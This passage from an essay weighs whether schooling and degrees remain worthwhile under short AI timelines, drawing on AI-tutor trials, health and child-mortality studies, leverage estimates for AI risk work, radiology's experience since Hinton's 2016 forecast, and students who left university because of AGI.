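| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* (August) | Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
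| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October) | Access to an AI tutor in courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course |

The gain in Sierra Leone was more than pupils there typically make in a year. *How to Build a Reader* cites an average effect on reading scores of 0.20 standard deviations for education programmes, though reading and maths gains aren't directly comparable. At the cautious figure of 3.3% more income per standard deviation, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would raise a pupil's later income by about 0.9%, or 13 dollars a year for someone earning 1,500 dollars. A programme that cost 15 dollars a pupil would repay that in just over a year of work, if the gain in maths lasted.

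Because the payback period is so short, almost all the risk from AI comes from the years before the pupil starts work. However, the stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained the most from the tutor, so a government that mainly wants to help pupils who are behind would get less benefit than the average gain suggests.

In Tennessee, the students seldom used the tutor, so buying access to AI doesn't guarantee that a school will spend less per unit of learning. The university result is more worrying because it suggests that a tutor can do harm. The three trials differ in age, country and subject, so they can't show which feature of a tutor matters. But the one clear success had a teacher in charge, and research on other AI tools is consistent with the idea that supervision helps. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted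 AI access hurt later exam results, while a properly structured tutor could improve them. It also cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI reduced software engineers' understanding without making them significantly faster. Those who handed over the whole task lost the most understanding.

### AI and self-control

Fudenberg and Levine suggest why people might use AI in ways that stop them learning. In their model, a junior researcher chooses each period between a short-term project with an immediate reward and a long-term project with a larger reward in the next period. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed at either. But only a researcher who works without AI can become skilled, and skilled researchers always succeed.

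For someone with perfect self-control, having AI available can do no harm, because they can always decline to use it. The model adds a cost of resisting temptation:

$$\text{cost} = \alpha(\tau - r)^2$$

Here $r$ is the immediate payoff of the project the researcher chooses, $\tau$ is the best immediate payoff available, and $\alpha$ measures how hard the researcher finds it to resist that best payoff. AI raises $\tau$, so working without AI becomes harder even for a researcher who never gives in.

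AI can reduce how much researchers learn. Some keep their ambitious long-term project but have AI do it, so they get the result without the skill. Others give up the long-term project for a quick one done by AI. Both happen when the researcher puts little weight on the future. A third group turns to short-term work without using AI, because the temptation to use it has made long-term work too unpleasant.

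AI can also push people to learn while leaving them worse off. Suppose an unskilled researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% with AI, a long-term project is worth 5 after discounting and a short-term one 1, and $\alpha$ is 5.5. Without AI, the unskilled researcher can do long-term work for an average payoff of 2, minus 0.88 for self-control, or 1.12. A skilled researcher could be certain of success today, so waiting is hard enough that short-term work is better, with a payoff of 1. Staying unskilled is therefore better. With AI, the unskilled researcher is strongly tempted too and can get no more than 0.8. A patient researcher now becomes skilled, but gets 1 instead of the 1.12 possible without AI.

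The model assumes that a person either uses AI for a whole task or not at all, so it can't represent a tutor that asks questions and withholds answers. It also assumes that a skill keeps its value. If students expect AI to end the premium soon, they have less reason to be patient, and in the model impatient people let AI do the work. That expectation could therefore reduce what students learn even if it turns out to be wrong. Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, so that beginners practise without AI and use it freely once they have the skill. A school that followed this advice would give up some of the savings from AI, because its pupils would still do the slow early work themselves.

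## Reasons to learn that do not depend on pay

Premise 3 of the short-timeline argument, that the worth of education lies in later earnings, is false as a general claim, because people also study to enjoy a subject, make friends, stay healthy and take part in public life. But these benefits weaken the argument only if they are large and would outlast the education premium. Students get some of them during the course, but others take decades, as pay does, and AI could reduce those too.

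### Benefits during study

A student who enjoys a course or makes friends on it has already benefited, whatever AI does in 2035. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which helps the parents the same day. These benefits fit Carle's claim that most of what a school offers comes immediately.

Reasons to learn that do not depend on pay can make up for a financial loss. Under Kokotajlo's March probabilities, the average American degree falls about 65,000 dollars short of recovering its cost. A student who would pay 16,000 dollars a year to be in college instead of going straight to work would roughly break even. Someone who would be just as happy with a job gains nothing from college life, and someone who hates classrooms is worse off than the financial loss alone suggests.

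### Health

Apart from higher pay, better health is one of the more thoroughly measured benefits of education. *Effects of education on adult mortality* (Balaj, Henson and colleagues, 2024) combined 603 studies from 59 countries. Compared with adults who had no schooling, those with 6 years had a 13% lower risk of dying, those with 12 years a 25% lower risk, and those with 18 years a 34% lower risk. Each additional year of schooling was associated with a 2.9% lower risk among adults under 50, but only 0.8% among those over 70.

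Most of the deaths that schooling might prevent would still come late in life, because few young adults die. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people die each year at 35, and 50 in 1,000 at 75. Four more years of schooling would then mean about 0.2 fewer deaths a year per 1,000 people at 35, and 1.6 fewer at 75. Someone who graduates at 22 in 2030 will turn 75 in 2083, and by then AI may have changed medicine so much that schooling makes little difference to who survives.

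Healthier and richer children tend to stay at school longer, so these figures don't prove that schooling lengthens lives. Only 12% of the estimates were fully adjusted for age, sex and marital status. Balaj and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, where studies with striking results are more likely to be published.

School reforms allow a better test because they keep some people in school longer than others born slightly earlier. In 1972, Britain raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16. In *Education reduces dementia incidence and mitigates genetic risk*, Barcellos, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) compared people born just before and just after the cutoff for the new rule. By the end of 2022, about 0.5% of the older group had been diagnosed with dementia, and the rate in the younger group was 0.2 percentage points lower.

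The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The people closest to the birthdate cut-off were only 65, so few had dementia yet. The researchers' main estimate is that a full extra year of school cuts the rate by 0.88 percentage points, which can't be literally true because the rate was only 0.61% to begin with. They attribute this to chance and conclude that the true reduction is probably at least a quarter.

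The extra schooling may have protected people partly by raising their pay. People affected by the reform were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have a household income of at least £31,000. Barcellos and colleagues contrast this with an earlier Swedish reform, which had little effect on income. A study of 1.3 million Swedes found that the Swedish reform had no effect on dementia. If money explains the difference, AI could remove much of this health benefit by eliminating the extra pay that schooling brings. The difference could also come from more stimulating work, which AI threatens too.

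German evidence is less encouraging still. *Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling* (Hollenbach, Schmitz and Tawiah, 2026) examines reforms that added a ninth compulsory year of school in West Germany. People with more schooling were healthier at every age up to 74, but the added year had no statistically significant effect on hospital stays, diagnosed illnesses, weight or self-rated health. More than half of 24 studies using similar methods also found no significant effect. A review cited in the paper concluded that such reforms seem to improve health only if they change pupils' classmates or raise their later pay.

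Other research suggests that education may have benefits that don't depend on pay. In South Africa, according to *Reaping the Rewards Later* (2021), an extra year of schooling lowered stress in old age and gave people a more positive view of those around them. The paper suggests that schooling protects older people's thinking mainly through these two effects. The improvement in healthy behaviour was small, at 0.054 standard deviations. *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* compares three methods of estimating schooling's effects, using data from 334,974 people in Britain. The methods mostly agreed on the direction of the effects on diabetes, strokes, smoking, deaths and intelligence. The paper also found evidence that schooling made people drink more and take less moderate exercise.

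The reforms kept reluctant teenagers at school for one more year, so they are weak evidence about a university degree. But they do suggest that a student shouldn't add a large sum for better health when calculating whether a degree pays off, especially if the calculation already includes the extra pay, which may be the reason for the better health.

### Benefits to children

Educating parents may also help their children survive. Balaj and colleagues cite a global review, *Parental education and inequalities in child mortality*, which estimates that each year of a mother's schooling lowers her children's risk of dying before five by 3.0%, and each year of a father's schooling lowers it by 1.6%. If 40 in 1,000 children would otherwise die before five, six more years of schooling for their mothers would save about 7 of them.

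The benefit to children's survival arrives much sooner than better health in old age. A girl who is 11 in 2027 may have children in the late 2030s. Her schooling will protect them even if AI has ended the extra pay it brings, as long as it helps mainly by enabling her to follow medical advice and not by raising her income. The most lives are at stake where many children die and many girls leave school early, so this is a much better reason to fund girls' schools in poor countries than to lengthen degrees in rich ones.

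### Karpathy's two phases

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, started an education company, Eureka Labs, in 2024. He explained why in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thought the AI companies would make much the same progress without him. His "personal big fear" was that AI would leave people on the sidelines with no power, as in *WALL-E*, a film in which machines do everything for idle humans. He thought education could prevent this.

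Karpathy says, "Pre-AGI education is useful. Post-AGI education is fun." Before AGI, people study because it helps them earn money. Afterwards, he expects them to study for the same reasons they now go to the gym. Machines do the heavy physical work, but people still exercise because it is enjoyable and healthy and makes them more attractive. As evidence, he points to aristocrats and the ancient Greeks, some of whom used their freedom from work to develop their minds and bodies.

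He thinks few people learn for pleasure today because most material is too hard or too easy for them. When he studied Korean, a good private tutor worked out from a short conversation what he knew, then kept giving him work at the right level. He said no AI could do that in 2025, but he expects one eventually will. Ordinary people might then speak five languages and know the basics of every undergraduate subject.

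Patel asked how learning for fun would keep humanity in control of AI. Karpathy conceded that keeping up is "a losing game" in the long term. He expects a transitional period in which people who understand a lot can still contribute. He thinks this period will probably end, and that learning might then become a sport, like powerlifting.

This concession separates two reasons for learning that Karpathy presented together. Knowledge gives people some control over AI only until the transition ends. Learning for fun can go on forever, but it doesn't address his fear, because people could speak five languages and still have no say in what AI does.

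Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that he could contribute more through education than at an AI company, but he has since moved further towards AI research. In March 2026 he said that AI agents would soon do most of the explaining, and that trying to explain things better than them felt like "a losing battle" (Paradžik, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy on the future of education*). *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes a talk in which he said people can outsource their thinking but not their understanding, since someone still has to know what is worth building. In May he joined Anthropic to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training new models (Roytburg, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects*). He called the next few years of AI "especially formative" and said he planned to return to education "in time" (Daring Fireball, 2026).

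### Learning without a financial reward

The comparison between learning and going to the gym works only for people who want the knowledge itself. Someone who wants to be fit has to do the exercise themselves, but someone who wants a letter translated can have AI do it and learn nothing.

The forum post *Will people be motivated to learn difficult disciplines and skills without economic incentive?* argues that few people will be. It responds to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had named individual tutoring as one of AI's greatest uses. The post lists four motives for learning hard things: competing with others, earning a living, enjoying the subject and doing good. If AI did all cognitive work, nobody would need to study for a living. Studying to do good would also be pointless, because AI would do more good than any student could. People would still compete, but mainly in games, and enjoyment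 of difficult subjects is rare or takes years to develop.

The author thinks that even if AI were safe, there is less than a 10% chance that at least 30% of people would flourish through learning and other hard mental activities. More people would probably take up surfing, bodybuilding or chess, which are easier to start and more immediately enjoyable.

Several people disagreed in the comments. One argued that people have a basic drive to feel competent, which would push them towards challenges once AI met their other needs. They also noted that mathematics professors could earn much more elsewhere, so money can't be their main reason for studying. Another said they had never learned anything as a child in order to earn more, and expected people to learn more if AI made it easier. A third said that people once learned some languages to fit in with an elite, and the author agreed that this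 had happened with French in 19th-century Russia.

The professors are weaker evidence than they seem, because they still earn a salary and their colleagues' respect. Mathematicians' reactions to AI also suggest that enjoyment can depend on doing something new or useful. Most of the young researchers in the MIT survey felt less motivated because of AI, although love of the subject had drawn them to it. Chess is a better example for Karpathy, because people still study it even though computers have long beaten the best players and very few people earn a living from prize money.

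Figures show that many people dabble in their free time but few go further. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that more than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2% centre their lives on it. The share who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022. Only about 20% of young Americans follow politics closely and take part beyond voting. Most people in these figures had jobs or schoolwork, so they might do more with more time, though the essay argues that this is unlikely because free time lets readers read more without turning other people into readers.

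Karpathy could reply that nobody has yet had a tutor good enough to make learning easy. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online course company Coursera, is trying to build one. Coursera has invested $100 million in his new company, which promises learning "that you want to do" and plans to show products by early 2027, according to LearnVector's *A new AI company from Andrew Ng*. But even a good tutor helps only the pupils who use it, and pupils in the Tennessee trial seldom used theirs.

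### Education as influence over AI

During Karpathy's transitional period, education might help people influence how AI turns out, as voters, officials or specialists. An extra year of ordinary school may do little to help voters do this. Hollenbach and colleagues cite research showing that the German reforms made people more favourable to immigration but did not change their democratic values or political participation. *What Will We Do?* reports that civic education in adolescence raises participation for decades. Both findings can be true, because what students are taught may matter more than another year at school.

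A 16-year-old who learns about AI in 2026 can vote in 2028, but is unlikely to hold a senior government post before the 2040s. If AI will surpass people soon, a course for officials already in office would do more good.

People who want to work on AI risk have to ask how much their work would achieve if AI came early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this *leverage*, and compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some people argue that the earliest date offers the most leverage, because fewer people are preparing for it and AI is more likely to take over. Forethought replies that the good done by preventing a takeover also depends on how well things would then go:

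$$\text{impact} = \text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without a takeover}$$

Forethought estimates that this future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if the date were 2035 than if it were 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It would also be 55% to 90% more valuable with 2035 than with 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may be able to make that larger cut in the 2027 case. Donors probably have more leverage if AI comes later, because new projects and staff need time before they can use more money well. The estimates are rough, and Forethought published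 them to invite criticism.

Students are in a different position from those researchers. Forethought considers outreach to school and college students much less valuable if advanced AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. Suppose someone could start work on AI risk now or study until 2030 first. Suppose also that 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, that the future is 1.4 times as valuable in the 2035 case, and that without studying they would reduce takeover risk equally in both cases. Studying would have to make them about 1.7 times as effective to be the better choice, or 2.4 times if they could reduce risk twice as much in the 2027 case. But most 18-year-olds could achieve almost nothing by the end of 2027, so they would give up little by studying.

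Training young people may also be worthwhile even if AI seems likely to surpass people soon. If that happens in 2027, what a 16-year-old is learning now will make little difference. But if governments or companies slow AI down, that pupil will have time to grow up and help, and a generation that understands the risks would be valuable.

This is a good reason not to abandon such training, but the probability of a slowdown still matters. If the chance is 10% and the training is useful only in a slowdown, it must do ten times as much good in that case to match a project that is equally useful either way. The money might also do more good paying people to campaign for a slowdown now. Ord's support for slow projects such as PhDs is easier to defend, because it requires only that AI might take longer than expected, with or without a deliberate delay.

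### More schooling, different schooling or no school

In places where girls leave school early, child survival is the strongest of these reasons for more schooling. The health evidence only weakly supports keeping teenagers in rich countries in school longer. Someone who wants to research AI risk or advise a government may need a degree, but others can learn through a job or a short course.

Voters' knowledge and people's use of free time are better reasons to change what schools teach than to add years of schooling. *What Will We Do?* reports that the share of American 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 14% in 2023, even though these children were already at school. The essay, written by the head of an organisation that teaches through Socratic discussion, calls for schools to give more time to the arts, philosophy and civic life, which would mostly mean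 using existing lesson time differently.

People can find friendship, music and sport outside school. The essay lists choirs, amateur orchestras, sports leagues, craft guilds and volunteer fire departments as groups where people can master something together. Adults could join these after AGI without having paid for a degree. Children depend more on school for such activities, because some parents would never sign them up for a choir.

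If learning becomes easier and more enjoyable after AGI, as Karpathy expects, an adult who wants to study for pleasure alone has a reason to wait. Someone who is 19 now could learn ancient Greek in 2040 with a better tutor, at a lower price and perhaps without giving up any pay. Waiting is riskier for a child if the taste for learning has to develop early. The essay reports that attitudes formed by late adolescence explain a third of the differences in how much adults read forty years later. Other causes explain the rest, so a late start isn't hopeless, but the finding is a better argument for teaching a seven-year-old to enjoy books than for sending a 19-year-old to university.

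## The cost of being wrong in either direction

Nobody knows the cut-off date in advance, so a student may study for a premium that soon disappears, or skip a degree that would have raised their earnings for decades. Premise 4 of the short-timeline argument, that the time and money have better uses now, depends partly on how much the student would lose from each mistake.

Take two 18-year-olds in autumn 2026. One goes straight to work and earns $37,500 a year until 2030 and $45,000 after that. The other takes the average American degree, pays $7,500 a year in fees, graduates in 2030, and then earns $45,000 plus the rising premium described earlier, which starts at $24,300. Both spend $30,000 a year on living costs and invest whatever is left at 5% a year after inflation. The student borrows at the same rate. The table shows what each owns, minus debts, when the premium ends. The calculation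 ignores tax.

| | Premium ends in 2033 | Premium ends in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Works from 2026 and invests | $85,000 | $582,000 |
| Takes a degree, then works | $62,000 in debt | $975,000 |

Someone who studies loses $147,000 if the premium ends in 2033, and someone who doesn't loses $393,000 if it ends in 2050. But the larger loss comes 17 years later and, at 5% interest, is equivalent to about $172,000 in 2033, so the two mistakes are about equally bad in money alone.

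### If AI's wealth is shared

People who call studying the safer mistake point to what happens after the premium ends. If AI surpasses people early, it could make the economy far richer. A $62,000 debt would then be a minor problem if the government shared this wealth, for example by paying everyone an income. Even without such payments, if ordinary jobs still paid $45,000, the graduate could clear the debt in just under five years. If AI surpasses people late, there is no windfall to share, and the worker without a degree earns less than the graduate for decades.

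However, the table covers only workers who never change course. If the premium still looked safe in 2030, the worker could enrol then, at 22. By 2050 this late starter would have collected 16 years of premium instead of 20, and would have given up higher pay while studying than an 18-year-old would. Ignoring interest, the degree would be worth about 60% of what it is worth to someone who enrols at 18. A worker can therefore partly reverse a decision not to study, but can't get back four years spent on a degree. Some people who put off college will never go, though, because returning to student life is harder after years of earning.

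*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, uses a similar argument to recommend preparing early for AI, saying that preparation makes people better at their jobs even if it proves unnecessary. The essay then warns that this logic "can justify almost anything" and proposes a stricter test, which is whether advice would be worth following even if nothing transformative happened for fifteen years. A degree begun in 2026 passes, because the graduate in the example would be about $39,000 ahead by 2041. But the test only guards against expecting transformative AI too soon. A student could also ask whether a plan would still be worthwhile if AI ended the premium in 2031, and the degree would fail that test.

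### If it is not shared

If most of AI's wealth went to the owners of companies, data centres and land, and pay collapsed, money saved beforehand could matter more than at any other time. Students would be in class for several of the last years in which people could earn and save. Those years might also be unusually well paid, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model can rise quickly before they collapse. With a cut-off in 2033, the worker in the example would have seven years of pay and the graduate three.

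Savings could also grow when AI arrives. If the worker's shares tripled in value in 2033, the $85,000 would become about $254,000, enough for more than eight years at $30,000 a year. The graduate would own no shares and still owe $62,000. Shares might therefore insure the worker against AI, because they could gain value when skills lost it. A degree pays most if AI comes late, when the student needs insurance least. But shares are unreliable insurance, because investors may already have overpaid for them, or the profits from AI may go to companies whose shares the worker doesn't own.

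Without a jump in share prices, the worker's savings would cover less than three years of living costs, or bring in about $4,200 a year at 5%. That is better than being in debt, but the worker would still depend on family or the government. The example also assumes that an 18-year-old saves a fifth of their pay at first and a third later. Someone who spent the money instead would have neither savings nor a degree.

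The choice therefore depends on how much a dollar matters in each case. Let $m$ be the value of a dollar after an early cut-off compared with a late one. The degree is the better choice if the chance of an early cut-off is below

$$p^* = \frac{G}{G + mL}$$

In 2033 dollars, a degree gains $172,000 if its pay premium lasts until 2050 and loses $147,000 if the premium ends in 2033. If a dollar matters equally in both cases, the degree is the better choice as long as the chance of the early cut-off is below 54%. If the gains from AI are shared and a dollar matters half as much after an early cut-off, that threshold rises to 70%. If pay collapses and a dollar matters twice as much, it falls to 37%.

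Ord's figures give about a 30% chance that AI arrives before 2033, which favours the degree in all three cases. Kokotajlo's March figures give 63%, which favours it only if governments share the wealth. These comparisons are rough because they reduce a wide range of dates to two, but they suggest a student's expectations about politics can matter as much as when they expect AI to arrive.

### Radiology since 2016

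Medical students have already had to decide whether to believe a forecast like this. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten, as a trainee radiologist recalled in The New Republic in 2024.

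American radiologists train for ten or eleven years after college. Someone who started medical school in 2016 would finish in 2026 or 2027, around the end of Hinton's longer estimate. If AI had replaced radiologists by then, this person would have had almost no career.

Instead, new radiologists are entering a profession short of staff. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) puts the previous year's survey average, about $520,000, at 48% above the 2015 level. Prices rose by about a third over the decade, so buying power rose by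 perhaps a fifth.

Hospitals are training more radiologists too. They offered 1,239 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, according to match results from the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026). In 2016 they offered 1,133, according to a user who quoted the official report in the forum thread *81 unfilled radiology spots this year*. *Match Day 2026* (Radiology Business, 2026) reports a 2026 total of 1,478 places including interventional radiology, a record and 5% more than in 2025.

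However, the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology training has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. Hospitals still filled 98% of their diagnostic places in 2026. The figures don't show how much of the fall is due to AI, but the writer in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

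The mistake would have been more serious if hospitals had made it. If they had taken no new trainees for five years from 2016, the country would have had about 5,700 fewer radiologists, equal to 15% of the number practising in 2022. Making up the shortage would also have taken years, because new trainees need about five years to qualify.

### Why the date was wrong

Hinton explained his error in Big Technology's June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He had not allowed for how many more scans people would want once reading them became cheaper. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans, while most radiologists do much more. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

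Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the interpretation, each radiologist could handle about 56% more scans, so hospitals would need just as many radiologists if the number of scans grew by that much. American use of imaging per patient rose by a similar amount, 60%, from 2000 to 2008, as hospitals replaced film with faster digital systems.

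AI has also done worse in hospitals than in tests. Mousa reports that a model's performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital where it wasn't trained, and that most models look for a single finding in one type of image. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Willison quotes, said in June 2025 that he knew of no particular task at which radiologists still beat AI. If Narayanan is right, radiologists are keeping their jobs for reasons other than being better than AI at individual tasks.

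The law is one such reason. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. The article disputes this, but if Katz is right, a change in the rules could quickly end part of the premium without further progress in AI.

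### Radiology as evidence about other jobs

Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *O-Ring Automation*, attended the 2016 conference and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He now separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on matters outside Hinton's expertise. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival shows that the air is safe, though its death might have a cause other than gas. Since radiology seemed especially exposed to AI, he takes its survival as good evidence that AI won't displace people elsewhere.

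In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, West (2025) disagrees because the law protects radiologists so heavily. West picked ten AI radiology products at random and found that patients could not legally use any of them by themselves. Only one had a billing code, which hospitals could use only if a person also did some of the work. A commenter replied that such products might be illegal partly because they don't work well enough, in which case the law is not a separate obstacle. Even so, Gans's comparison holds only for jobs with similar protection. Software developers and translators don't need a licence, so the health of radiology is weak evidence about the future of those jobs.

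Hinton's mistake is also weak evidence against today's AI timelines. West thinks it was an offhand remark, while current forecasters use measured trends and give a range of dates. The mistake was mainly about how soon AI would replace people in a job, so it is a better reason to expect a gap between AI's arrival and the cut-off date than to expect AI to arrive late. Forecasters can also err in the other direction, as the superforecasters did when they underestimated progress over the recent 18 months that Todd examined.

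If Hinton was wrong only about the date, his warning applies more strongly to people starting medical school now. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings* reports him saying that he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would turn five years into fifteen and move the date to 2031. Someone who starts medical school in 2027 will not finish training as a radiologist until 2037 or later. Demand for scans and the law offer that student some reassurance, but the passing of the original deadline does not.

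The New Republic reports that some trainees plan to take the best-paid job they can find and save until the work disappears. Studying is part of that plan because it will let them save so much. A radiologist who put aside a quarter of $571,000 would save more in one year than the worker in the example has after seven years. The plan makes the most sense for someone close to qualifying.

### Deciding a year at a time

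A new American medical student in 2016 had three or four years to watch what AI did before deciding on radiology, because students apply for a specialty near the end of medical school. Being able to learn more before committing is the option value of studying in stages. It is greatest when a student expects to learn something useful before the next decision and can still act on it without losing much time or money.

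Undergraduates can also reconsider each year, but leaving halfway is expensive because much of the premium comes only with the diploma. Suppose a student who started in 2026 is deciding in 2028 whether to leave. The table uses illustrative shares to compare a degree in which each year brings 25% of the premium with one in which the first three years bring 10% each and the final year brings 70%. The amounts are in 2028 money, at 5% interest.

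| Result of leaving after two years, compared with finishing | Each year brings 25% | Final year brings 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Premium ends in 2033 | $77,000 better off | $44,000 better off |
| Premium ends in 2050 | $44,000 worse off | $154,000 worse off |
| Chance of a 2033 cut-off needed to justify leaving | 37% | 78% |

If a diploma itself adds a lot to earnings, a student should be much surer before dropping out that AI will soon end that advantage. The diploma may add less to a particular student's earnings than the average gap between graduates and dropouts, because the two groups differ in other ways.

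A student who is unsure can often take a leave of absence instead of dropping out. If the cut-off date is fixed, a year's leave costs about one year of premium, or roughly $25,000 for an early cut-off, while the student earns ordinary pay. That is a modest price for keeping the option of finishing the degree, provided the student goes back. A student who completed the average degree in three years would save $45,000 and gain an extra year of premium, for a total benefit of about $69,000.

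### Students who considered leaving

In February 2025 a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 asked the Effective Altruism Forum for advice in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* (Kuperman, 2025). The student was considering dropping out or changing subject, and said they were already worse at coding than ChatGPT. The prediction site Manifold gave a 48% chance of AGI before 2028, and the median forecast on Metaculus was 2030. One commenter pointed out that an AI could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing four specific tests, which is much easier than doing every part of an office job.

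Another commenter strongly advised against dropping out for almost anyone who wanted an influential career, unless they had an excellent alternative. The commenter thought AI might even make degrees more valuable as signals. If applicants can use AI to do well on employers' work tests, employers learn less from those tests and may rely more on diplomas. That would increase the diploma effect, so students who left midway would lose more.

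The choice Kuperman faces has changed since then, even without any change in AI. In early 2025, three and a half years of costs remained. Assuming the average degree and the large diploma effect above, and ignoring interest, finishing would have paid off only if the premium lasted until about 2035. By December 2026, only a year and a half remained, so the premium needed to last only until 2032. The financial case for finishing had therefore become stronger, unless Kuperman's expected cut-off date had moved at least three years earlier. A computer science student might need the premium to last beyond these dates, because firms are hiring fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI.

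Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, summarises an August 2025 Forbes report about Harvard and MIT students who took short timelines seriously. Alice Blair, who left MIT because of AGI, was working as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return. Nikola Jurković, who had graduated from Harvard, thought AI might automate the whole economy in five or six years (2030 or 2031). The AI researcher Gary Marcus called AGI within five years "extremely unlikely".

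Blair enrolled in 2023 and would normally have graduated in 2027. If Jurković's dates were right, that would have left three or four years to earn the graduate pay premium. Assuming average costs and the same large diploma effect, someone who stayed for the last two years would have ended up $20,000 to $40,000 worse off than someone who left. Blair's own figures would differ because MIT's costs and its graduates' pay are both higher than average. If Marcus was right, leaving would probably cost far more than $20,000 to $40,000.

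Blair, however, had a job in the field she wanted to work in and was not choosing mainly for the pay. Premise 4 may well be true for someone in that position. An employer that hires people without degrees may pay them as much as people with degrees. But other employers might pay more for a degree, and Blair could need a job with one of them if AGI takes longer than she expects.
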